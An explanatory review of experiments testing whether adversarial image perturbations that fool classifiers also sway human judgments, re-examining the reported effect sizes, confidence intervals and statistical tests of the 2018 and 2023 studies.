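# Effect sizes, statistical power and replication in studies of adversarial images shown to people

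## What do these experiments measure, and how is a small effect expressed?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The network is usually an image classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs to compute, from a new picture's pixel values, a probability for each category on a fixed list. A classifier may label an altered photograph of a vase "cat" with high confidence, while people still see a vase. Many researchers took this as a sign that networks and people see differently. Since 2018 a few teams have tested that assumption on people, and the experiments with subtle alterations of ordinary photographs found that people's answers shifted by about 2 to 9 percentage points. To interpret effects of that size, readers need to know what was compared and in what unit the result is reported.

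### Perturbations, their size and their transfer

The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Most perturbations in the human experiments have a target class, the wrong category they are meant to push the answer towards. To make the network label a picture of a vase "cat", a computer works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's probability for "cat". It moves each value a little in that direction, then repeats both steps. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) moved the values in steps of 2 levels.

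The perturbation size, written ε, limits how far the altered image can differ from the original. Digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and ε is the most that any of these numbers may change. With ε = 2, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 118 and 122. With ε = 32, it can end up between 88 and 152, and a viewer can notice the difference. The change does not have to be invisible for an image to count as adversarial. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if it did, no image could be adversarial for people, because a picture that changes a person's answer has changed what the person perceives. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered photograph.

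A perturbation computed on one network often misleads other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training images. Researchers call this transfer and measure it on held-out networks, which were not used to make the images. Perturbations computed on several networks together usually transfer better. The common procedure averages the networks' scores and looks for pixel changes that improve the average, which favors changes that affect most of the networks over changes that exploit a quirk of one.

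Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. They treat the chosen networks as a sample from all the networks one could have trained. A perturbation that works only on the sample is then a case of overfitting, like a statistical model that fits its own data but predicts new data poorly. In their analysis, the shortfall from the best possible perturbation equals a constant minus both how badly the average network does on the image and how much the networks' predictions vary. These two quantities cannot both be maximised at once, so there is a trade-off between them. They recommend using more networks, more varied ones, and simpler ones where overfitting is a problem, and they checked this advice with 54 models.

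Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations on ten networks and, for their main comparison, kept only images that fooled all ten. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used six networks for most of their online experiments. In both studies, the participants take the place of the held-out network. Nobody has equations for the human visual system from which to compute perturbations, so any effect on people must come through transfer.

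### Pushed towards a class, or only harder to see

Suppose people glimpse a photograph of a cat that a computer has perturbed towards "dog", and they answer "dog" more often than they do for the clean photograph. The perturbation may contain something dog-like that people pick up. It may also act as visual noise that makes the cat harder to make out, so people guess more often. If "cat" and "dog" are the only choices, about half of those guesses are "dog". Only a dog-like signal would mean that people and networks respond to the same thing. A comparison with the clean photograph cannot distinguish the two explanations, because random speckle could also increase errors.

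The experiment therefore needs a control image with equal distortion. Researchers usually use a flipped control, in which the perturbation is mirrored before it is added to the unmirrored photograph. The pixel changes have the same strength and much the same texture, but they land in the wrong places. A dark line that ran along the edge of the cat's ear may now cross its paws. Flipping removes nearly the whole effect on networks. Elsayed and colleagues found that flipped perturbations changed the answers of two held-out networks on at most 1.5% of images, compared with 57% to 89% for unflipped ones. If people also make more errors with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one, general noise cannot fully explain those errors.

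The 2018 experiment mirrored the perturbation top to bottom, while Veerabadran and colleagues mirrored it left to right in one of their online experiments. They regard left-right mirroring as the stricter test because the two sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than its top and bottom do.

A perturbation and its flipped copy can be equally strong but do different amounts of damage to the photograph. The fitted perturbation may cover the parts of the cat that distinguish it from a dog, while the flipped copy leaves them clear. People would then make more errors with the fitted version even if it contained nothing dog-like. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this possibility about the laboratory images themselves. The flipped control therefore rules out a general effect of noise, but not the possibility that the fitted perturbation hides critical features.

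One way to avoid this difficulty is to remove the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures, such as an airplane, perturbed towards "cat" or "dog", and offered only those two answers. Damage to the airplane gives participants no reason to prefer either. Veerabadran and colleagues used a related design with two versions of one photograph, each perturbed towards a different class. They asked which version looked more like one class in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like the other class in other blocks. A participant who simply prefers the cleaner-looking version will pick it under both questions, so those choices cancel out.

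### A forced-choice trial

These experiments rely on forced choice, a task in which participants must pick one of the offered answers. If people were simply asked what the picture shows, they would say "airplane" or "vase" nearly every time, and a weak influence would not show up in their answers.

In a trial of the 2018 experiment, the participant sits 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looks at a cross for half a second to a second. A photograph of an airplane, perturbed towards "dog", then replaces the cross for 63 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns follow, each shown for 20 milliseconds, to interrupt further processing of the image. The participant has a little over two seconds after the last pattern to press one button for "cat" or another for "dog". Pressing "dog" counts as choosing the target class. Over the session, equal numbers of pictures have "cat" and "dog" as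 their target, so someone who presses at random or always presses "dog" scores 50% on average.

In the online version, both pictures stay on the screen until the participant answers. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a plain-language account by two members of the team, gives an example. The participant sees two copies of a photograph of a vase, one altered with "cat" as its target class and the other with "truck", and is asked "Which image is more cat-like?" People typically reported that the choice felt arbitrary. Random guessing would again select the "cat" copy 50% of the time. In tasks with more possible answers the chance rate is lower, for instance 11% with nine.

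### The same result in different units

The simplest measure is the shift, which is the difference in percentage points between how often people give a response to adversarial images and how often they give it to a control, or would give it by chance. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people each complete 24 trials with two possible answers and choose the target class 52% of the time, a shift of 2 points from chance. The group chooses the target 1,248 times out of 2,400, compared with about 1,200 if everyone guessed, so the average person chooses it about half a time more than the 12 expected by chance. This could happen if, for example, the perturbation determined the answer on 4% of trials and people guessed on the other 96%, choosing the target on half of those (4 + 48 = 52).

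Cohen's d expresses the same result relative to its noise. It divides the difference by the standard deviation, which here describes how far individual scores typically lie from the group's average. Scores from only 24 trials scatter widely. If everyone has the same underlying rate of 52%, the standard deviation is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 24), or about 10.2 percentage points, and

d = (52 − 50) / 10.2 ≈ 0.20.

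By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The rule is a poor guide here because d depends on how many trials each person completes. The following variations on the invented experiment illustrate this, all with 100 participants and the same 2-point shift.

| Trials per person | Standard deviation (points) | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
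| 1 | 50.0 | 0.04 | 42% to 62% |
| 24 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 50% to 54% |
| 96 | 5.1 | 0.39 | 51% to 53% |

The participants' perception is the same in every row. Longer sessions average out more of the guessing, so the same shift gives a larger d. Real participants also differ in how strongly they respond, which lowers d slightly. If their underlying rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the d of 0.20 becomes 0.18.

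A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value 95% of the time. Recruiting more people narrows the interval but leaves d about the same. In the 24-trial case, the unrounded interval begins just below 50%, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Under that standard, guessing alone would produce a departure from 50% at least as large as the one observed in fewer than 5% of studies.

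Some researchers count people instead of answers. In the invented experiment, about 50% of participants would choose the target on more than half of their trials and 16% on exactly half. A researcher who split the ties evenly could report that 58% of people "agree with the network above chance", which sounds like more than a 2-point shift. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used a count of this kind. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that it can mislead readers about the degree of agreement. In one task with 48 possible answers, 88% of participants counted as agreeing with the network, although the average participant matched its label on only about 10% of the images. They calculated that a blindfolded group would reach 45% by the same count.

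Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. Dujmović and colleagues, for example, chose 200 participants per experiment, which they calculated would give 80% power for a d of 0.18 when the same people take part in both conditions. In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data. The plan states what they will test, how many people they will recruit, whom they will exclude and how they will analyse the answers. A direct replication repeats the original method with new data, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. If a conceptual replication fails, the change of method may be the reason.

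### The human studies

Only some of the studies listed below used subtle perturbations of ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone mostly used fooling images, which are synthetic patterns that a network labels as objects, and Dujmović and colleagues used only these. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered faces by several methods, including a perturbation computed on 14 networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from standard networks, which have ordinary training, with perturbations from robust networks, which have also been trained on adversarial images to resist them. Two later studies generated whole pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) concerns ambiguous digits, and Reznik, Sipper and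 colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures on which two robust networks disagree.

The studies do not all measure perturbation size in the same unit. Gaziv and colleagues limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes across the image, which allows large changes in some places if others stay small. A norm of 30 in their images equals a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. Yuan and colleagues use the mean squared error, and their range of 200 to 800 corresponds to about 14 to 28 levels. The 38 laboratory participants from the 2018 study appear again in Experiment 1 of the paper by Veerabadran and colleagues, so the table counts them once.

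| Year | Team | Images and perturbations | Participants | Setting and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Elsayed and colleagues | Photographs, ε = 32 or 40, ten networks | 38 | Laboratory; 63 or 71 ms; two answers |
| 2019 | Zhou and Firestone | Mostly fooling images; also visibly altered digits, photographs and 3D objects | 1,800 recruited for eight experiments | Online; mostly guessing the network's label |
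| 2020 | Dujmović and colleagues | Fooling images | 200 in each of five experiments | Online; three to ten options |
| 2020 | Yuan and colleagues | Human and monkey faces and noise patterns, several methods | 4–5 per altered image | Online; at least 1 second; two answers |
| 2023 | Veerabadran and colleagues | Photographs, ε = 2 to 16, several networks | 389, 396, 389 and 396 in four experiments | Online; no time limit; choice between two images |
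| 2023 | Gaziv and colleagues | Photographs, standard and robust networks, ℓ2 limit | 119 | Online; 200 ms; nine answers |
| 2025 | *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* | Generated digits | 400, of whom 246 analysed | Ten answers |
| 2026 | Reznik and colleagues | Generated pictures that divide robust networks | 64, of whom 60 analysed | Online; no time limit; two answers |

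## What did the 2018 laboratory experiment find, and how strong is its evidence?

Elsayed and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments at Google Brain and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2018. They reported that people who glimpsed a perturbed photograph made more errors, and that the perturbation influenced which wrong answer they gave. The paper gives significance levels for both results but no effect sizes. Readers have to judge the strength of the results from a table of counts in the supplement and a statistical summary of the same data, which a larger team including all seven original authors published in 2023.

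### The set-up

The 38 participants came from the researchers' own institute, though none worked on the team's projects. Each session used one pair of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 categories. Most people could not name many of these categories, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", so the team merged narrow categories into the six familiar ones. Thirty-five people sorted cats and dogs, 24 sorted spiders and snakes, and 32 sorted broccoli and cabbage. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

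Each photograph stayed on the screen for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, before the masking patterns replaced it. At that speed people make some mistakes even on clean photographs, so a weak influence can show up in the error rate. The short display also leaves the brain little time to send signals back from later to earlier stages of visual processing, which the networks in the study could not do at all. To make the networks' input more like human vision, the team first blurred the picture away from its centre, removing fine detail that someone looking at the centre could not have made out.

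Each picture belonged to one of four conditions:

- clean, a photograph of one of the two classes, with its pixel values compressed into the range from 40 to 215;
- adversarial, the same kind of photograph with a perturbation of ε = 32 towards the other class in the pair;
- flipped, the photograph with its perturbation turned upside down;
- false, a photograph of something else, perturbed with ε = 40 towards one of the two classes.

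The compression left room to add or subtract 40 levels without going below 0 or above 255. It also reduced the contrast of the photographs, so a change of 32 levels was 18% of the remaining range. Elsayed and colleagues chose an ε large enough to make an effect more likely, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the original class. A picture had to fool all ten networks, except in the false condition, where seven were enough. The researchers also removed photographs whose overall color or brightness gave away the answer, such as those with large green lawns, nearly all of which showed dogs.

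One reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues wondered whether participants had confused the two buttons, whose meanings changed at random between sessions. The published paper mentions labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback at the start. Any remaining confusion is very unlikely to have produced the result, because clean, adversarial and flipped pictures appeared in the same sessions, and a confused participant would have made extra errors on all three.

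### When neither answer was right

In the false condition, a participant might see an airplane and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs, people chose the target class significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The bias was strongest for spider and snake, weaker for cat and dog, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The difference between the pairs was significant (p < 0.05).

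Elsayed and colleagues plotted the rates as bars and did not print their values. In his 2023 reading notes on the paper, Tony Feng gave a rough estimate of the bias, presumably from the chart, of 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the pair. If his estimate is about right, people picked the target class on 51 to 55 of every 100 trials.

Another reviewer objected that the bias might be explained by cats and dogs looking alike when people see them only briefly. This objection is weak for the false condition, because the two targets were balanced, so a general resemblance between the classes would not push the rate above 50%.

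The rule for keeping pictures may have biased the result. An unaltered photograph of a fox looks somewhat like a dog, and it is probably easier to push towards "dog" than towards "cat". If the team discarded many pictures that fooled fewer than seven networks, the remaining pictures with "dog" as their target may have looked slightly more dog-like from the start. People would then choose the target more than half the time even if the perturbation had no effect on them. The experiment compared the false condition with 50%. A safer baseline would have been the same photographs without a perturbation, or with a flipped one. The size of any bias depends on how many pictures the rule excluded, which may have been few because networks are easy to fool at ε = 40.

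Elsayed and colleagues also looked at how quickly people answered. Participants were fastest on spider and snake, slower on cat and dog, and slowest on broccoli and cabbage. The researchers report a correlation of −1 between response time and bias (p < 0.01), meaning that people answered faster where the bias was stronger. They suggest that participants felt more confident when the perturbation influenced them more.

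That correlation is calculated from three points, one average for each pair. Three pairs can fall in six orders, so the order of speed would match the order of bias one time in six by chance. The p-value is small because the three points also lie almost exactly on a straight line. But each average has its own sampling error, which would normally blur even a perfect relationship, so the close fit must be partly luck. The pairs also differ in many other ways, and people may decide faster about snakes than about cabbages for reasons unrelated to bias.

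The researchers found the same tendency within pairs when they grouped the answers by response time, but the support is uneven. The slides for a talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), show p-values of 0.31, 0.05, 0.27 and 0.22 for four of these comparisons. When the correct answer was available, the pattern reversed. People took longer over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones for all three pairs, although only two of the comparisons reached significance. In the paper, the researchers suggest that features of the true class and the target class were competing. That may be so, but if both faster and slower answers can count as signs of an influence, response times add little evidence that the influence exists.

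### When the right answer was available

In the other three conditions, one of the two buttons was correct. Averaged over all trials, people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The comparison with flipped pictures is more informative, and that difference was significant for cat and dog and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001 for each), and borderline for spider and snake (p = 0.05). The paper again shows the accuracies only as bars. Feng's notes give a drop of about 7 points on adversarial pictures.

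The supplement also reports how many people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on the others. The table below gives those counts and adds an exact sign test.

| Pair | People | Less accurate than on clean | Less accurate than on flipped | Sign test against flipped, two-sided p | Paper's all-trials p against flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | 0.18 | < 0.001 |
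| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | 0.02 | < 0.001 |

A sign test ignores how much worse each person did and asks only in which direction they differed. If an adversarial perturbation did no more harm than its flipped copy, each person would be as likely to do worse on one as on the other, as in a coin toss. For cat and dog, the two-sided p-value is the probability that 35 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 13:

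p = 2 × [C(35, 22) + C(35, 23) + … + C(35, 35)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.18,

where C(35, 22) is the number of ways to choose 22 people out of 35. To reach p < 0.05, the cat and dog test needed 24 people in the expected direction and had 22. Spider and snake needed 18 and had 16. Broccoli and cabbage needed 23 and had exactly 23. Since there are three tests, a cautious analyst would multiply each p-value by three, which takes even the smallest from 0.02 to 0.06.

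The calculation treats everyone not counted as having done better on adversarial pictures. If some of them scored the same on both kinds of picture, a sign test would leave them out and the p-value would fall a little. For example, one tie in the cat and dog group would lower it from 0.18 to 0.12.

The same data can give p < 0.001 in one analysis and 0.18 in another because a simple test on all the trials treats each of the thousands of answers as independent evidence. Suppose 35 people each answer 100 adversarial trials with 75% accuracy and 100 flipped trials with 80% accuracy. That makes 3,500 answers of each kind. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference (its typical sampling error) would be about 1 point, and p would be below one in a million.

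But answers from the same person are related. Some people are more affected than others, and more trials on one person do not show how the next will respond. Suppose the drop varies between people with a standard deviation of 14 points, which is about what the 2023 summary implies. The standard error across 35 people is then 14 / √35, or 2.4 points, and the same 5-point difference gives p ≈ 0.04. A sign test on these people would usually give an even larger p-value, because it ignores the size of each drop.

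The two kinds of analysis also weight people differently. In an average over all trials, someone with 950 trials can count almost seven times as much as someone with 140. That is reasonable for testing whether these 38 people answered differently in this experiment, but less suitable for testing whether other people would do the same, which matters because the paper's conclusions concern human vision in general.

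With 40 trials of each kind and an accuracy near 80%, chance alone typically moves the difference between a person's two scores by about 9 points. That would often hide a real drop of 6 or 7 points, or even make it look like a gain, so the counts do not show that a third of the participants were immune.

The three pairs also rank differently in the two parts of the experiment. Broccoli and cabbage had the weakest bias in the false condition but the clearest result against the flipped control, while spider and snake had the strongest bias and the least certain drop in accuracy. The rankings would probably be more similar if both parts measured the same influence. Fewer people sorted spiders and snakes, which may explain some of the difference. The vegetable perturbations may also have mostly hidden useful detail, which would lower accuracy without drawing people towards the target class.

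The most striking results come from single pictures. According to the slides by Elsayed and colleagues, all seven people who briefly saw one adversarial picture of a dog called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the clean photograph and one of six for the flipped version. Four of six people mistook an adversarial picture of a spider for a snake, compared with one of four for the clean photograph. None of 13 people made that mistake when they could look at the adversarial spider for longer. The researchers picked these examples from hundreds of photographs because the effect was so visible, and the average effect was far smaller.

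### 91 scores from 38 people

Veerabadran and colleagues later combined the three pairs into one comparison. The average error rate was higher on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference (t(91) = 4.463, p < 0.001, d = 0.66). The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, so the interval and t-value imply an average rise of about 6.5 points and a standard error of about 1.5. The test was one-tailed, so it checked only for a rise in errors, but this makes no practical difference because the two-tailed p-value would be about 0.00002.

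If the rise averages 6.5 points with a standard deviation of 14, about 68% of scores should go in the expected direction, which is close to the 67% (61 of 91) that did in the three groups combined. At that rate, a sign test on 35 people would be significant only about half the time, so the two non-significant sign tests are weak evidence against an effect.

A more serious concern is that the 91 counts person-by-pair scores (35 + 24 + 32), which come from only 38 people. If every participant contributed at least one score, between 15 and 24 of them must have completed all three pairs. Someone who is unusually sensitive to perturbed cats may also be unusually sensitive to perturbed spiders, and in that case the second score adds less information than a new participant would.

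The possible damage has a limit, which the group sizes are enough to work out. Let m be the number of pairs a person completed and ρ the correlation between the effects that the same person shows on different pairs. If the scores are about equally noisy, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + ρ × Σ m(m − 1) / 91,

where the sum runs over all 38 people and comes to between 136 and 154. In the worst case, ρ = 1, the factor is 2.5 to 2.7. The t-value then falls from 4.46 to about 2.7 or 2.8, the two-sided p-value rises to about 0.01, and the confidence interval widens to roughly 2 to 11 points. The real correlation must be lower than 1, because guessing adds fresh noise to every session. So the combined rise in errors survives this objection, although its size is less certain than the published interval suggests. The calculation concerns new people only. Whether new photographs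 would give the same result is a separate question.

The combined test also has the weakness of the flipped control, which cannot rule out that the fitted perturbation merely hid critical details. The false condition was meant to settle this, but the main 2023 article omits it from its account of the experiment. The 2018 study therefore has its best statistics for the more ambiguous of its two results. For the bias towards the target class, it gives significance levels, an unlabelled bar chart and a comparison with 50%.

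### Two ways to compute Cohen's d

By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.66 lies between medium and large. That value matches the formula for two separate groups, as if 91 people had seen adversarial pictures and another 91 had seen flipped ones:

d = t × √(1/91 + 1/91) = 4.463 × 0.148 ≈ 0.66.

In fact each participant saw both kinds. The corresponding formula for repeated measures is

d = t / √91 = 4.463 / 9.54 ≈ 0.47.

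The published t(91) also suggests repeated measures. The number in brackets is normally the degrees of freedom, which would be 90 for 91 paired scores but 180 for two separate groups of 91 people each. The team appears to have reported the number of scores instead, as it did when it wrote t(50) for a test on 50 people.

The two formulas divide the same 6.5 points by different standard deviations. The separate-groups version uses the spread of people's scores within each condition, and the repeated-measures version uses the spread of the differences between each person's two scores. Either can be a legitimate measure. Multiplying the repeated-measures value by √(2(1 − r)) gives the separate-groups value, where r is the correlation between people's scores on adversarial and flipped pictures. The result is 0.66 only if r is zero, which would mean that people who do well on flipped pictures are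 no more likely than anyone else to do well on adversarial ones. That is implausible when the same person does the same task in the same sessions. With r = 0.5 both definitions give 0.47, and with r = 0.8 the separate-groups value drops to 0.30. The published 0.66 is therefore probably too high under either definition. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed the credits for one figure and added missing references, but the corrected article still gives 0.66.

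The choice of formula changes d but not the shift in percentage points, so comparing experiments by d can be misleading when their formulas differ. The 2023 article also reports a cat and dog task without a time limit, in which 50 other people made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of flipped ones. It gives d = 0.45 for that task, which matches the repeated-measures formula (3.19 / √50). Compared with the 0.66 for the time-limited task, unlimited time seems to have weakened the effect by about a third. The repeated-measures formula gives 0.47 for the time-limited task and 0.45 for the unlimited one.

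## What did the 2023 online experiments find with smaller perturbations and unlimited time?

In the 2018 experiment, people saw strongly altered pictures (ε = 32 or 40) for less than a tenth of a second. Most research on adversarial images uses much smaller changes, and people normally look at a picture for as long as they like. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran four main experiments online (Experiments 2 to 5), with ε between 2 and 16 and no time limit. In Experiments 2 to 4, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favored, even at ε = 2.

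### Two versions of one photograph

Participants answered questions like the one about the vase, choosing which of two altered versions of a photograph looked more like the target class. The researchers asked them to use their own judgment and said they would compare the answers with a machine's. Each person answered 96 scored trials about one target class, or about one pair of classes in Experiment 4. Each person also had eight catch trials with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered cat beside an unaltered dog. The session ended after one failed catch trial, or two in Experiment 4, and the researchers did not analyse the answers from those sessions.

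People at home sit at different distances and angles from different screens. To allow for this, the team computed each perturbation on randomly rotated, shrunk and shifted copies of the photograph, looking for pixel changes that worked on the networks across all these copies.

Both versions show the same cat or the same omelette, so the content of the photograph gives no reason to prefer either. The experiments differ in what the researchers paired:

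| Experiment | Photograph | The two versions | Participants | Average shift (95% confidence interval) | Cohen's d at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Of the target class | Perturbed towards the class; perturbed away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | Of something else | Perturbed towards the target class; the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
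| 4 | Of something else | Perturbed towards the target class; perturbed towards another class | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Experiment 5 set two kinds of network against each other and needs separate treatment.

### What each pairing rules out

Participants in Experiment 2 answer the most natural question, such as which of two versions of a cat picture looks more cat-like. Both versions are perturbed with the same ε, so a general dislike of altered pictures would not favor either. But a perturbation that raises the networks' score for "cat" may sharpen the cat, and one that lowers the score may blur it. People would then call the sharper cat more cat-like without responding to anything unusual in the perturbation.

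Sharpening is a less plausible explanation in Experiment 3, because sharpening a photograph of an omelette does not make it look more like a cat. But the flipped control may be less visible than the fitted perturbation, because the same pixel changes can stand out against one part of a photograph and be hard to see against another. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this and found that people saw the fitted versions as more distorted, but they report that perceived distortion did not explain the choices in Experiment 3.

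Experiment 4 dealt with distortion more directly by alternating its questions between the two target classes, which cancels out any fixed preference for the sharper or the more distorted version. People's choices changed with the question.

The drawback is that participants have to answer an odd question. In two examples from Elsayed and Mozer, they have to say which of two pictures of an omelette is more cat-like and which of two pictures of traffic lights is more sheep-like. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret such questions differently. These differences would mostly add noise, which makes a real effect harder to find but is unlikely to create a false one.

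The choice of classes is a more serious limitation. The four pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, so every pair combined an animal with a manufactured object. Perturbations towards animals may add fur-like texture or curves, and perturbations towards objects may add straight edges. A participant could then pick the omelette image with more fur-like texture for "cat" and the one with more straight edges for "truck". People and networks would still share a sensitivity, but to something much coarser than the difference between a cat and a dog. Experiment 3 counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a mirrored perturbation contains the same fur-like texture. A cat and dog pair in Experiment 4 would have tested the explanation better.

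### The size of the shift

Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, the shift was about 4 points in Experiment 2 and about 6 points in Experiments 3 and 4. With a 6-point shift, the average participant agrees with the networks on about 54 of 96 trials, compared with 48 expected from guessing.

The article reports a partial eta squared of 0.25 to 0.29 for these averages. That figure describes each person's average over the whole session, after much of the guessing has cancelled out, so it does not mean that the perturbation explains a quarter or more of people's choices. The published F statistics imply a Cohen's d of about 0.6 for the same averages.

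At ε = 2 the shift was statistically significant in all three experiments, after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002 or lower). In Experiment 4, participants chose the target class on 52% of these trials, while a held-out network chose it on 85.3%. The article's main text gives no percentage for the other two experiments, but the shift can be estimated from the d values. If each perturbation size made up a quarter of the trials, each participant judged 24 pairs at ε = 2. As in the invented 24-trial experiment, a d of 0.18 to 0.20 then corresponds to a shift of about 2 points. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, team member Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said the bias at ε = 2 was 2 to 3%.

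The talk also included a live trial at ε = 2. Sohl-Dickstein estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the version perturbed towards "cat" than for the one perturbed towards "truck". That is 60 to 40, or 10 points from an even split. The audience saw only one pair, which the speaker had picked, and people could see how others voted, so this demonstration adds almost nothing to the evidence.

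The shift grew with ε in all three experiments (p < 0.001 in each). If the shift in Experiments 3 and 4 was about 2 points at ε = 2 and 6 points overall, it averaged about 7 points across the three larger sizes. The same calculation gives an average of nearly 5 points for Experiment 2. The growth was probably slower than proportional, because a shift that doubled whenever ε doubled would go from 2 to 4, 8 and 16 points and average 7.5, which is above all three confidence intervals.

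### Differences between classes

Some target classes produced larger shifts than others (p < 0.001 in each experiment). With four equal groups, the published test statistics give the spread of the class averages:

standard deviation between classes = average shift × √(4 × F for class / F for the overall shift).

For Experiment 3 this is 6 × √(4 × 19.86 / 140.6), or about 4.5 points. It is about 4.4 points for Experiment 4 and about 2.3 for Experiment 2. In Experiments 3 and 4, the typical difference between one class and the average was almost as large as the average shift. Each class had its own group of about 100 participants, but chance differences between groups of that size would account for only about 1 point. How much the shift grew with ε also differed between classes in Experiments 3 and 4, and less clearly in Experiment 2 (p = 0.067).

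The interval of 5 to 7 points therefore describes how new participants would probably respond to the same four classes or pairs. A new class could plausibly produce an effect close to zero or above 10 points. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size, because all twelve conditions (four in each of three experiments) showed a shift significantly above chance.

### Do people and networks respond to the same pictures?

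If people and networks pick up the same signal, the pairs that sway networks most should also sway people most. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the average human choice on each pair with the preference of a held-out network. The rank correlations were 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4 (p < 0.001 for each). A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Based on the squared correlations, one ranking accounts for about 2%, 8% and 3% of the variation in the other.

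These figures probably understate the agreement. The degrees of freedom imply 1,536 pairs per experiment, so each pair received only about 24 judgments, and chance adds an error of about 10 points to each pair's measured shift. If the true shifts also vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, even a network that ranked the pairs perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.7.

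The team appears to have pooled all four perturbation sizes, since 1,536 equals 96 pairs for each of four conditions at each size. This may also push the correlations upwards. Larger perturbations have more effect on both networks and people, so pooling would produce some correlation even if the two agreed on nothing about individual photographs. Differences between classes could do the same. Separate correlations within each class at a single ε would show how much of the agreement concerns individual photographs.

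### The team's other checks

A handful of pictures with unusually obvious changes could have caused the whole effect. To check this for Experiment 4, the team tested whether the shifts for individual pairs followed a normal distribution, and found no clear departure from one in almost all conditions. The test could miss a moderately uneven effect, because much of the variation between pairs comes from guessing, which is itself roughly normally distributed. But no pair can shift choices by more than 50 percentage points from chance, so at least 12% of the pairs must contribute to produce an average shift of 6 points.

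The team also looked at whether more visible perturbations, such as texture in a plain sky, had more influence. They measured visibility with a structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in the original and altered pictures, and found no credible evidence of a link. The index only approximates what people notice, so they could have missed a weak link.

In another task, participants named the object in a single altered picture. They made relatively few errors even at ε = 16, so the perturbations had not made the pictures of omelettes recognisable as cats.

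When the researchers shuffled the data and repeated the analysis, the effects disappeared, so the method of calculation alone is unlikely to have produced the shift. Shuffling does not rule out the alternative explanations for Experiments 2 and 3, because an effect caused by a preference for sharper or more distorted pictures would also disappear.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked which kind of network produces perturbations that influence people more. A convolutional network scans a picture with small filters and combines their outputs layer by layer, a design loosely inspired by the visual system. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at any layer. The team trained two networks of each kind on the same data. The two groups had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3%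 and 86.6%.

They first repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each group. About 380 participants chose the target class on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention perturbations, both reliably above 50%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.062), with a confidence interval from 0 to 2 points. That interval includes differences as large as the 1.5-point convolutional shift, so the result does not establish that the two kinds are equally effective. Both shifts are well below the 5 to 7 points of the original Experiment 4, possibly because each perturbation came from two networks instead of six, which usually weakens transfer.

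In Experiment 5, 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed towards the same class with ε = 16. One perturbation came from a pair of convolutional networks and the other from a pair of self-attention networks. Asked which version looked more like the target class, participants chose the self-attention version on 60% to 63% of trials (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d was 0.91, which is large by the usual rule of thumb and more than four times the values at ε = 2.

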